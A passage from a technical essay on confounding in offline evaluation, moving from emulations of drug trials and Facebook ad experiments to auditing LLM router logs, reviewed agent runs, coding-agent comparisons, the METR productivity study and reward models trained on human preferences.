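Comparing people who start a drug with people who don't is prone to confounding by indication. Someone who starts digoxin this month has probably just seen a doctor, perhaps because they were getting worse, while a non-starter may not have had an appointment. Of the digoxin starters, 87% had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, compared with 34% of the non-starters.

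Fan and colleagues suggest that it might have helped to use an active comparator, which means comparing patients who start one drug with patients who start another for the same problem. For example, patients with atrial fibrillation who start digoxin could be compared with those who start another drug to slow the heart. That would probably remove some of the bias, but it would answer a different question unless the other drug had no effect on survival.

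A good comparator for beta-blockers is harder to find. Digoxin has almost no effect on survival, but doctors give it to patients quite different from those who get beta-blockers.

Evaluating an AI policy for when to start vasopressin means comparing treated patients with patients whom doctors chose not to treat yet, which is close to comparing users of the drug with non-users. A policy for choosing between two similar drugs is a better candidate for offline evaluation.

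### RCT-DUPLICATE

Offline estimates agree much better with randomised trials when the comparison is more favourable. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports on RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration. The team used insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials, most of which had active comparators. They matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered each protocol before analysing the outcomes.

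| Measure of agreement | All 32 trials | 16 closer emulations | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of effects | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion about significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate within the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Gap small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The team classed an emulation as close if the claims data could reproduce the main features of the trial. Trials that began treatment in hospital, for example, could not be emulated closely because claims do not record drugs given there. They made this classification after the fact, so the better results in that column need confirmation. They had also selected trials that looked feasible to emulate. Removing one or two outlying trials moves the overall correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86.

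Fan and colleagues say that only 56% of these emulations agreed with their trials. That figure uses the strictest version of the significance test, which does not count it as agreement when a study met the trial's non-inferiority standard but also found a benefit.

The average error was close to zero, but individual estimates often had large errors. We would expect 95% of the differences to fall between factors of about 0.68 and 1.48. Applying those factors to the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 gives a range from 0.55 to 1.20. This range is only a rough guide, because the differences include chance variation in the trials and OVISS was a different kind of study.

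The published figures also show that adjustment moved the estimate closer to the trial result in 21 of the 30 emulations with a combined result, moved it further away in 8, and left it unchanged in one. The unadjusted estimates already benefited from comparing patients who were starting one of two drugs.

The failures had several causes. In IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, the ratio was 0.85, compared with 1.13 in the emulation. Patients had to stop their usual maintenance drugs when they entered the trial, which ordinary patients do not do and which can itself cause flare-ups. In SAVOR-TIMI, a diabetes trial, the ratio was 1.00, compared with 0.81 in the emulation. The emulation used a much cheaper class of drugs in place of the placebo, and claims data capture differences in wealth poorly.

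The emulation of PARADIGM-HF, a heart failure trial, did not reproduce the trial's result, even though the trial compared two active treatments rather than a treatment and a placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.80 in the trial and 1.02 in the emulation. Hidden confounding may have contributed to the difference, but the trial also had a preliminary treatment phase, and the claims data measured its outcome imperfectly.

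Negative controls did not reliably identify the emulations that failed. The emulations of PARADIGM-HF and IMPACT both passed the checks on their control outcomes, major bleeding and pneumonia. These controls are chosen to detect confounding, so they will not detect a discrepancy that arises because a trial made patients stop other drugs.

Sometimes the trial result is the outlier. Two sister trials of the same blood thinner, EINSTEIN-DVT and EINSTEIN-PE, found ratios of 0.68 and 1.12, while their emulations gave 0.75 and 0.67.

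### Predictions made before the trials reported

Predicting the result of an unfinished trial is a stricter test, because nobody can adjust the analysis to match the result. According to the Margolis Institute's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026), the RCT-DUPLICATE team predicted the results of seven trials, six of which have reported. Four of those six predictions were statistically compatible with the trial results. The closest was for SOUL, a diabetes trial, where adjustment moved the estimate from 0.54 to 0.85 and the trial found 0.86. The furthest off was for GRADE, where the team predicted 1.01 and the trial found 0.79.

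Six trials are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and predictions are more likely to be compatible with a small trial because its interval is wider. The interval for PRONOUNCE, one of the four successes, ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any sensible prediction would have been compatible with it.

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger review with the opposite weakness, because every emulation in it came after its trial had reported. It collected 106 pairs of trials and emulations. The correlation between their results was 0.58, rising to 0.83 for the 62 closer emulations, and 79% of all pairs were statistically compatible. But only 17 of the 49 studies had registered a protocol, so researchers may well have left some failed emulations unpublished. The review also cites a survey of 16 comparisons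 in which the observational study came first. Those observational studies used less careful designs and exaggerated effects on mortality by a factor of about 1.31.

### Advertising experiments with rich data

Research on advertising shows that even very detailed records may not be enough to remove confounding. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 Facebook ad experiments, with a median of 7.3 million users each. Each experiment withheld an ad from a random control group. To imitate an ordinary campaign, the researchers set the control group aside and compared users who saw the ad with eligible users who did not.

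Facebook tends to show ads to people who are likely to respond, so an ad can look effective even if it has no effect. The researchers adjusted for over 5,000 user characteristics, including earlier purchases and Facebook's predictions of how users would respond. They used matching and double machine learning, a doubly robust method with flexible models. The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which an ad increased each outcome among people who saw it.

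| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the experimental estimate in about 75% of the 1,673 comparisons. Both methods usually reduced the bias, but rarely by enough to bring their estimates close to the experimental ones.

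Gordon and colleagues consider this "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem.'" Although an automated auction decides who sees an ad, the platform does not keep all the details of each auction, so the log lacks some of the reasons for the decisions.

The insurance claims in RCT-DUPLICATE contained far less information about each person than Facebook's data, yet they often produced estimates closer to the trial results. This is probably because a doctor's choice between two similar drugs may depend little on how the patient will fare, while Facebook chooses who sees an ad partly based on who it expects to respond.

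### Testing a log with a small trial

A hospital can test an estimate from its own log by randomising some patients. Suppose the hospital with the 1,000-patient log, which omits severity, randomises another 400 similar patients. If 25% of the treated patients and 35% of the untreated patients die, the trial's estimate is that treatment lowers mortality by 10 points (95% interval 1.1 to 18.9). The estimate from the log is that treatment raises mortality by 8 points. The gap of 18 points is 3.3 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 randomised patients, the gap would be 1.9 times its standard error, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance.

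With enough data, a test for any confounding will reject almost every real log, because few are completely free of it. In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) therefore test whether the confounding exceeds a given strength, set by the sensitivity parameter Λ. For each value of Λ, the log is consistent with a range of treatment effects. If the trial's result is outside that range by more than chance can explain, the confounding must be stronger than Λ. The smallest value that the test does not reject is a lower bound on the strength of the confounding.

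In the example, the most favourable effect that the log allows is the lowest death rate under "treat all" minus the highest under "treat none". Setting this equal to the trial's result, in deaths per 1,000 patients, gives

$$170\left(1+\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right) - 130\,(1+\Lambda) = -100 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Lambda \approx 1.80$$

This would be the lower bound if the trial had no random error. With 400 patients, the true benefit could be as small as 1.1 points, which lowers the bound to about 1.36, ignoring random error in the log. That is still above 1.31, the value at which the log no longer supports "treat none".

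The true Λ in this example is 4, far above both bounds. Because the model puts no limit on how strongly the hidden factor affects survival, a much smaller Λ could produce the same bias. A high lower bound is therefore a reason to distrust the log, but the log may still be badly confounded when the bound is low.

The method also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, treatment has the same average effect in the trial and the log. The log must cover every kind of patient in the trial. *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (2026) points out that a gap between the two sources' estimates may come from confounding, a real difference in effects, or both. Randomising patients at the hospital that produced the log makes a real difference in effects less likely.

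### Which results transfer to a new policy

A log can give exactly the same estimate of a treatment's effect as a trial and still give a misleading estimate of a policy's effect. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of old and young patients, and treatment lowers mortality from 35% to 25% in both groups. As in the original example, doctors treat old patients more often when they are severely ill, but they do the reverse with young patients. The log records age but not severity.

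| Death rate | Old | Young | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log estimate, treated | 34% | 16% | 25% |
| Log estimate, untreated | 26% | 44% | 35% |
| True rate, treated | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| True rate, untreated | 35% | 35% | 35% |

For the whole population, the errors cancel and the estimate from the log equals the result of a trial. But a policy learned from the log would treat only the young. The estimated death rate under that policy is 21%, while the true rate is 30%, which is higher than if everyone were treated. Learning makes this problem more likely because algorithms tend to select actions whose value is overestimated from the log.

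Comparing the log with the trial separately for old and young patients would expose the problem, but would require more randomised patients. *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (2026) notes that trials often record more about patients than observational studies do, and recommends using the extra variables to form the groups, which can make an omitted confounder easier to detect.

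Researchers can also evaluate some policies using only data from the randomised patients. In a trial that assigned treatment by coin flip, every propensity is one half, so importance weighting is free of hidden confounding. It can be used to evaluate any rule that chooses between the same treatments, at the same point in care, based on characteristics that the trial recorded. It cannot be used to evaluate doses that the trial did not test, and randomising the first decision does not remove confounding from later ones.

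In BenchExCal, a method from the RCT-DUPLICATE team, analysts emulate a finished trial, measure how far their result differs from the trial's, and correct the estimate for a related question by assuming a similar error. According to the Margolis Institute slides, this assumption is untestable. In one example, analysts used a trial of injected semaglutide, a diabetes drug, to correct an estimate for the tablet form. The scaled error was +0.10 with weighting and −0.12 with matching, so the direction of the correction depended on which of the two they used.

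Bertsimas, Koulouras and colleagues (2025), in *The R.O.A.D. to clinical trial emulation*, go further and force the average to match the trial's. In their example of chemotherapy after liver surgery for cancer, if five-year survival without recurrence is 44% in the records and 49.5% in the trial, they give more weight to treated patients who did well until the two figures match. They say this removes the effect of unobserved confounding. But the match is guaranteed, so it is no evidence that the estimates for particular groups are right. The same adjustment would not change the estimates for the old and young patients above, because their overall averages already match the trial. Checking the group estimates against the trial's own data, as the team behind the original trial did, is a more meaningful test.

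### What a method's record can tell an auditor

RCT-DUPLICATE and Fan and colleagues both used propensity score matching, with very different results. A method's record of reproducing trial results is therefore useful to an auditor only if the earlier comparisons resemble the new one in how people chose the treatment and what the data contain.

Advertising research provides a rare measurement of how quickly past experiments become less useful for predicting new results. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, trained a model on past experiments to predict the effects of new campaigns. It explained 87% of the variation in results for advertisers it had already seen and 72% for new ones. Accuracy fell by 25 percentage points when the model predicted travel campaigns from other industries, and by 21 when it predicted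 across years. Even within one company's platform, the model needed hundreds of experiments to predict well, and with 50 it explained only 37% of the variation.

Almost no comparisons of offline estimates with randomised trials exist for sepsis policies. Of the 106 pairs that Wang and colleagues reviewed, two came from intensive care, and 99 concerned drugs, most often in cardiology or cancer. The 79% agreement across these pairs therefore cannot be taken as the probability that an offline estimate for a sepsis policy is right.

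A more relevant check is whether the same log can reproduce a trial of the same treatment. Before relying on the OVISS estimate, for example, an auditor could use its records to emulate VASST, one of the randomised vasopressin trials. If the emulation found a large effect that the trial had ruled out, that would be strong evidence against the estimate for the AI rule. A match would be weaker evidence for the estimate, because doctors' reasons for giving vasopressin at all may differ from their reasons for giving it early.

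## Auditing comparisons of language models and agents from usage logs

A router is a program that selects which language model answers each prompt, usually to save money by keeping the stronger model for harder prompts. The 1,000-patient table also describes a router's log if patients are read as prompts, severity as difficulty and deaths as wrong answers. The router sends 80% of the hard prompts and 20% of the easy ones to the stronger model. That model's error rate is ten percentage points lower on both kinds of prompt, yet it gets 34% of its prompts wrong overall, compared with 26% for the weaker model. A company that saw only the overall rates might drop the stronger model and end up with more errors.

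Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, warn that routers of this kind make larger models look worse than they are. Users who choose a model themselves seem to sort tasks similarly. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, studied a week of usage from February 2026. Paying users chose Opus, its most capable model class, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but only 45% of educational ones. For every extra $10 an hour that a type of task pays, the share using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points in the Claude app and by 2.8 points among developers who call the models from their own software. Anthropic also found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. If better-paid tasks tend to be harder, difficulty affects both the choice of model and the outcome.

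### When riskier runs get more review

Safety measures for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can look harmful for the same reason. Suppose a company has an agent do 1,000 jobs, 200 of them risky. Staff review 80% of the risky jobs but only 10% of the routine ones while they are under way. Review halves the rate of incidents, such as deleted files.

| Runs | Number | Incidents | Incident rate |
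|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, reviewed | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Risky, not reviewed | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Routine, reviewed | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Routine, not reviewed | 720 | 36 | 5% |
| All reviewed | 240 | 18 | 7.5% |
| All not reviewed | 760 | 44 | 5.8% |

If staff reviewed every run, 4% would have an incident, compared with 8% if they reviewed none. Reviewed runs nevertheless have more incidents than unreviewed ones, which makes review appear to cause them.

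Review can also affect which incidents reach the log. Suppose nobody notices half of the incidents in unreviewed runs. The recorded rates for those runs fall to 10% for risky jobs and 2.5% for routine ones, the same as with review. An auditor who adjusts perfectly for risk would conclude that review has no effect. Further adjustment cannot help, because the log is missing outcomes. The auditor has to look for incidents the same way in every run, for example by having one program check the files afterwards.

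### Who made the choice

What an auditor can do about confounding depends on who chose the model and what the log kept.

| Who chose | What the log holds | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| A machine | The probability of each choice | Weight by the logged probabilities |
| A machine | The choice, but not every feature behind it | Recover the missing features |
| A user | The choice, but not the reasons | Randomise some choices, or bound the bias |

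The router in *OrcaRouter* (2026) picks one model per request and gets a score only for that model's response. This is called a contextual bandit problem. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) explains that some standard algorithms for this problem make a share of their choices at random.

If the router records the probability of each choice at the time, importance weighting works even when the log does not include difficulty. In the example, the logged probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give the correct error rate of 25% for sending every prompt to the stronger model, just as adjusting for severity did for the patients. Estimating the probabilities afterwards would not work, because the log omits difficulty.

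The router must have a nonzero probability of choosing each model for every prompt. If it always picks the model with the highest predicted score, every probability is 0 or 1 and there is no overlap. Choosing at random for 5% of prompts restores the overlap, but with two models, only 2.5% of the prompts that the router would otherwise send to the weaker model reach the stronger one. Each of those prompts gets a weight of 40 (1/0.025), so the effective sample size may be small.

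The auditor should attribute each outcome to the model the router originally chose. Otherwise, if the stronger model times out and the weaker one answers, or a dissatisfied user reruns the prompt on another model, the outcome is credited to one model while the logged probability is for another.

### Features that the team stopped using

Recommender systems, which choose the products or adverts that a website shows, produce similar logs. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo show how ordinary engineering introduces hidden confounding. They point out that it should in principle be impossible, because these systems act only on recorded information.

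Their example has two user features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. On day 0, the system recommends at random. The team trains a model on that day's clicks using only $x_1$ and deploys it on day 1. This is sound, because $x_2$ had no influence on the day 0 recommendations. The team then adds $x_2$, so the recommendations on day 2 depend on both features. But $x_2$ is too much trouble to maintain, so the team trains the day 3 model on day 2's log using only $x_1$.

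The same procedure worked on day 0, but $x_2$ has now influenced both the recommendations and the clicks. In a simulation with 400,000 samples, the click rate falls on day 3. It recovers on day 4, when the training data again come from a system that used only $x_1$. To avoid the problem, the team would have to average over the discarded feature:

$$P(c \mid \text{do}(a), x_1) = \sum_{x_2} P(c \mid a, x_1, x_2)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)$$

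Here $c$ is a click, and $\text{do}(a)$ means that the system makes recommendation $a$ regardless of the user's features. The formula requires $x_2$, so a team should keep logging a feature for as long as the team uses data from the period when that feature affected decisions. To audit a router that once used a difficulty score, the auditor needs the old scores.

An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two systems, can prolong a system's poor performance. Suppose system A uses $x_1$, system B uses both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the team retrains both on the combined log. System A keeps learning from B's recommendations, which depended on $x_2$, so it performs badly for as long as the test runs. The test measures A's click rate correctly, but A would do better if the team launched it alone and retrained it on its own log. Training each system only on its own users' data during the test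 solves this problem, but leaves each system with less training data.

Separate teams can create the same problem without discarding anything. One team might predict clicks and another sales, using different features, while the system combines both predictions to decide what to show. Merkov and colleagues explain that each model then omits features that influenced the decisions in its training data.

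Their premise that the machine's reasons are all available does not always hold, as the incomplete records of Facebook's ad auctions show.

### Adjusting for the prompt

A router's log usually contains the prompt, so an auditor can try to adjust for it. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) train a new router on logs that record only the chosen model's result. They summarise each prompt $x$ as an embedding, a list of numbers, and assume that the result for one prompt does not depend on the models chosen for others, that the embedding captures every confounder, and that there is overlap.

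They estimate the result that each model $t$ would have had with a doubly robust formula:

$$\hat Y_x(t) = \hat r_t(x) + \frac{\mathbb{1}[T=t]\,\big(y - \hat r_t(x)\big)}{\hat p(t \mid x)}$$

where $T$ is the logged model, $y$ its result, $\hat r_t(x)$ a regression prediction and $\hat p(t \mid x)$ the estimated propensity. The new router learns to make choices whose estimated results are as close as possible to the best available.

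The researchers tested it on SPROUT, a set of 44,241 prompts that 13 models had all answered. They simulated a log by keeping one answer per prompt. The scores below are accuracy minus a penalty for cost, so higher is better.

| Router trained with | No cost penalty | Highest cost penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Every model's answers | 85.99 | 58.83 |
| The log, ignoring selection | 66.88 | 38.97 |
| The log, with a separate regression for each model | 83.34 | 54.33 |
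| The log, with an adapted older router (neural network version) | 83.46 | 34.69 |
| The log, with the new method | 84.97 | 56.95 |

With no cost penalty, the new method recovers nearly all of the 19 points lost by ignoring selection. Separate regressions, which use no propensities, already recover most of those points. At the highest cost penalty, however, one router corrected for selection scored below the uncorrected one.

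The simulated log was also a fairly easy test. The simulation picked models with a probability that increased with their accuracy on the given prompt. An embedding cannot fully capture that accuracy, so the second assumption was violated. If accuracy is either 0 or 1, a model that would answer correctly was about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that would not. A model that gets half of some type of prompt right would seem to get about 70% right. This inflates every model's accuracy in much the same way, so their ranking mostly stays the same. In contrast, a router that sends hard prompts to the strongest model can reverse the ranking.

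Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and other logged context are enough to remove confounding. This information is least likely to be enough when users choose the model, because they have reasons they never type. A developer may know that two colleagues have already failed to fix a bug, or may pick the model an experienced friend recommended.

In Anthropic's data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap fell to about three points when comparing conversations about the same narrow task, and was about four after also adjusting for the model, country and type of use. Anthropic suggests that people learn to use Claude better, but adds that early adopters may differ in other ways and that people with poor results may have left. If experienced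 users also prefer one model, its success rate will look too high even after adjusting for the task.

### Combining a log, a small experiment and replay

Researchers can give an old prompt to every model, whereas they cannot treat a patient a second time from the same starting point. But they cannot observe how the user would have reacted to the new answers. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, build a method around this difference between answers and reactions.

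Their causal graph has five variables: the context $X$, which includes the prompt, the user's hidden state $U$, the chosen model $A$, the output $M$ and the user's rating $Y$. The confounding comes from $U$, which affects both the choice of model and the rating. The model affects the rating only through its output:

$$U \to A, \qquad U \to Y, \qquad A \to M \to Y$$

Lenient readers may choose a model that writes short summaries, while demanding readers choose one that writes longer ones. The short summaries then get better ratings partly because their raters are more lenient. Comparing ratings of identical text does not remove this bias, because the readers who saw the short summary in the log are still disproportionately lenient.

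The method therefore takes ratings from a small experiment that assigns models at random, and replays old prompts to find out what each model would have written. Let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average rating of output $m$ for context $x$ in the experiment. The theorem gives the value of model $a$ for one context, $q(x,a)$, and its value overall, $\mu(a)$:

$$q(x,a) = E_{M \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid x,a)}\big[r^*(x,M)\big], \qquad \mu(a) = E_X\big[q(X,a)\big]$$

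where $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the distribution of replayed outputs. The proof has four steps:

1. Random assignment makes the model unrelated to the user's hidden state. Given the context and the model, the output is also assumed to be unrelated to that state. The average $r^*$ therefore reflects the ordinary mix of users, whichever model wrote the output.
2. A given user is assumed to rate a given output in the same way whether the user chose the model or the experiment assigned it. Ratings from the experiment therefore apply to ordinary use.
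3. Replay is assumed to produce each output as often as the deployed model would. Averaging $r^*$ over replayed outputs then gives the model's value for that context.
4. The contexts in the experiment are assumed to represent the population of interest, so averaging over them gives the model's overall value.

The proof does not use the log, so it holds however confounded the log is. For any model in the experiment, the average rating from randomly assigned users already estimates $\mu(a)$, so Jin and Syrgkanis overstate the role of replay when they say that both the experiment and the replay are necessary. Replay mainly makes better use of scarce ratings. If 100 ratings cover 20 models, each model has only about five, but a shared scoring rule lets a rating of one model's output inform the estimates for the others.

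### Six ways to use the log

The log can still make the scoring rule more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six estimators that use the log to different degrees. Their first benchmark has 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarising systems, with one stored summary for each pair. A language model scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four invented user types weighted those scores differently.

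The researchers simulated logs in which the type of user influenced the choice of system. They then measured regret, the loss from recommending the system with the best estimate for an article instead of the truly best one. The last column shows how far each estimator's regret exceeded the lowest regret in the same setting, averaged over 48 settings.

| Estimator | How it uses the log and the experiment | Extra regret |
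|---|---|---|
| EXP-Only | Fits ratings from the experiment alone | 8.8% |
| OBS-Only | Fits ratings from the log alone | 7.9% |
| Representation-EXP | Learns a short description of outputs from the log, then fits the experiment's ratings to it | 77.6% |
| Grounded | Fits the log's ratings, then corrects them with the experiment | 7.9% |
| CVCI | Pools both sets of ratings, with a weight chosen by testing on the experiment | 4.8% |
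| CVCI-Residual | Fits the log first, then pools both sources to fit the remaining errors | 24.0% |

The log alone did slightly better than the experiment alone, so the simulated confounding cannot have hurt the results much. Each random rating was still far more useful than a logged one. Under the simpler of two scoring rules, 200 random ratings gave a regret of 0.0118, while 20,000 logged ratings gave 0.0123.

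An auditor usually wants to know which model is better on average. Representation-EXP estimated each system's average score most accurately, although it was the worst method for choosing a system for each article. Its typical error in estimating these averages was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.048 for the log alone and 0.084 for the experiment alone.

The second benchmark used stored patches from coding agents for bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Representation-EXP did best when the reward depended mostly on the patch's size and focus. It fell behind the methods that relied on logged ratings once the weight on fixing the bug exceeded about 0.25. The description it learned contained little information about whether a patch worked.

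Jin and Syrgkanis created the log and the experiment in both benchmarks by resampling the same stored outputs. The results are useful for choosing an estimator, but they cannot show how strong the confounding is in a real log. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend a live randomised evaluation before any deployment decision.

### Why replay fails over many turns

Jin and Syrgkanis limit their theorem to a single round of generation by a model with no memory of the user. Step 1 requires the output to be unrelated to the user's hidden state once the context and the model are fixed. A longer exchange breaks this condition. An expert who sees an agent editing the wrong file will correct the agent, while a novice may let it continue. The final code then depends on the user's skill, which may also have affected the choice of agent.

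Adding the user's replies to the context does not solve the problem. The replies respond to one agent's work, so they are partly a result of the choice under study, like the second-day severity in the hospital example. Replaying them to another agent would also produce nonsense, such as a user asking the agent to undo an edit it never made.

An agent that gets one instruction and then works alone is easier to replay. If researchers can restore the code, the tools and the agent's memory exactly as they were, they can treat the whole run as a single output. Replaying a run is much harder if the agent used live websites or worked alongside people.

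A model can answer the same question differently depending on who asks it. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users enter the same prompts in their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time in calls with no user history, but 35% of the time in the users' accounts. Some of this gap may come from the chat products' settings rather than personal history, but replaying the prompts without either would give wrong results.

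Long runs can also lead to a version of the "treat none" mistake. Harder tasks lead to both longer runs and more failures, so a comparison across tasks might wrongly suggest stopping long runs early. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. In comparisons of agents on the same task, however, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6.

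This comparison also does not prove that more steps help, because better agents may take more steps. It was possible only because nearly every agent had attempted every task. In a usage log, normally only one agent attempts each task, so the auditor cannot make the same comparison.

### Selection into an experiment

Randomisation removes confounding among the tasks that enter an experiment, but people can still choose which tasks enter. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, encountered this problem when it measured how AI tools affect software developers' speed. Its first study, in early 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). A second study began that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers submitted each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

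By then, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for ten developers from the first study (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because AI would likely have helped most with the missing developers and tasks.

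A reanalysis of the submitted tasks fits this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 12% speed-up for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

Holding back tasks in this way is not confounding, because chance still decided which of the submitted tasks allowed AI. The comparison is fair for those tasks but a poor guide to all the work that developers do. In a confounded log, the comparison can be wrong even for the tasks in the log.

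METR's study had a further problem that affects the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose half of all tasks take two hours without AI and half take ten, and AI cuts both times by 20%. The average is then 4.8 hours with AI and 6 hours without. If developers abandon half the long tasks when they cannot use AI, the average for finished tasks without AI drops to 4.7 hours, and AI appears to slow developers down slightly.

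METR is considering running shorter and better-paid experiments, using fixed tasks, and randomising developers instead of tasks. Randomising developers would reduce selection bias in the tasks but worsen it in the developers.

Usage logs can have both selection bias and confounding. Anthropic notes that users bring Claude tasks they are more confident will succeed. A success rate from its logs therefore applies to those tasks, and a comparison of two models within the logs can still be confounded.

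### A protocol for one claim about a coding agent

Suppose a company's developers have been choosing between two coding agents, and someone claims that agent B would fix more bugs than agent A. The target trial could look like this.

| Part | Protocol |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Bug reports in named repositories, with no earlier attempt by an agent, opened while both agents were available |
| Strategies | Give the bug to a fixed version of A or B, with the same tools and spending limit |
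| Assignment | Random in the target trial; the developer's first choice in the log |
| Time zero | The moment the developer first hands the bug to an agent |
| Follow-up | 14 days, even if the developer gives up on the agent |
| Outcome | The agent's patch is in use on day 14 and passes the same automated tests for both agents |
| Causal contrast | Difference in the share of bugs fixed, according to the first agent chosen |
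| Analysis | Weight by the estimated probability of the choice, given the report's text, the repository and the developer |

Using the developer's first choice of agent matters because developers may turn to B after A has failed. If the analyst counted those second attempts as B's, B's results would include bugs that A had already failed to fix. The analyst should not adjust for run length or the number of messages, because the agent affects both.

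The agents can also affect each other's results. If A leaves a mistake in the code, B may struggle with the next bug, which violates the first assumption in Tsiourvas and colleagues' method. The analyst should at least check whether the results change after excluding bugs in files that the other agent edited recently.

Suppose the log has 2,000 eligible reports with similar recorded details, half assigned to each agent. B fixes 60% of its bugs and A fixes 50%. A possible negative control is whether a person had tried and failed to fix the bug before time zero. Neither agent can have affected that, but it should reflect how hard the bug is. If someone had already failed to fix 12% of B's bugs and 20% of A's, developers were probably giving B the easier ones, and its ten-point lead is probably larger than it would be on equally hard bugs.

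A sensitivity analysis shows how little confounding it would take to remove the lead altogether. The calculation is the same as for the 1,000 patients, except that each agent's weights sum to 2,000. B's lowest possible result, with the largest weight on its 400 failures, meets A's highest, with the smallest weight on its 500 failures, when

$$2{,}000 - 400\,(1+\Lambda) = 2{,}000 - 500\left(1+\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Lambda = 1.25$$

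At that point, both agents could have a true success rate of 55%. A Λ of 1.25 means that a hidden factor can move the chance of choosing B from 50% to between 44% and 56%. In Anthropic's data, the share of tasks using Opus was 51% overall and 45% for educational tasks, a 1.27-fold difference in the odds. A developer's private sense of how hard a bug is could easily matter as much, so this log would not be good evidence that B is better.

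The company could get much better evidence by randomly assigning about 385 new bugs to each agent. If the true fix rates were 60% and 50%, an experiment of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To avoid the problems METR had, developers would have to enter every eligible bug in the experiment before learning which agent it will get, and the analyst would have to count abandoned bugs as not fixed.

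## Auditing reward models and agents trained on human behaviour

Companies use logs of human behaviour to train models as well as to compare them. Chatbots learn partly from reward models, which predict human approval, and some agents learn to copy what people did in the same situation. If the log omits something that influenced people's behaviour, the model can learn the wrong pattern, and an evaluation based on the same log may not reveal the error.

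### How a reward model learns from choices

In the usual setup, a person reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score, $r$, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores into the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

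Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 80% of people prefer the first response, the odds are 4 to 1, and its score ends up about 1.39 points higher (the natural logarithm of 4). The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it, just as subtracting a patient's prognosis from the reward left the true difference between two policies unchanged.

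Frauen and colleagues describe preference data in causal terms. The prompt is the context (like a patient's record), the pair of responses is the treatment, and the choice between them is the outcome. They also point out that preferences can be circular: people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can represent such preferences, even if the data are unconfounded.

### When people write the prompts they judge

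If a company assigns prompts to judges at random, every kind of prompt gets the same mix of judges. In a usage log, people judge answers to their own questions, so whatever led them to ask may also affect which answer they like.

Suppose half of all users are experts and half are beginners. Whatever the question, experts prefer a technical answer to a simple one 90% of the time, and beginners 20% of the time. Half of the prompts contain jargon. Experts write 80% of those and 20% of the plain ones. In the log, users prefer the technical answer 76% of the time after a prompt with jargon and 34% of the time after a plain one. A reward model trained only on the text will attribute this difference to the jargon, although in this example the wording has no effect on anyone's preference.

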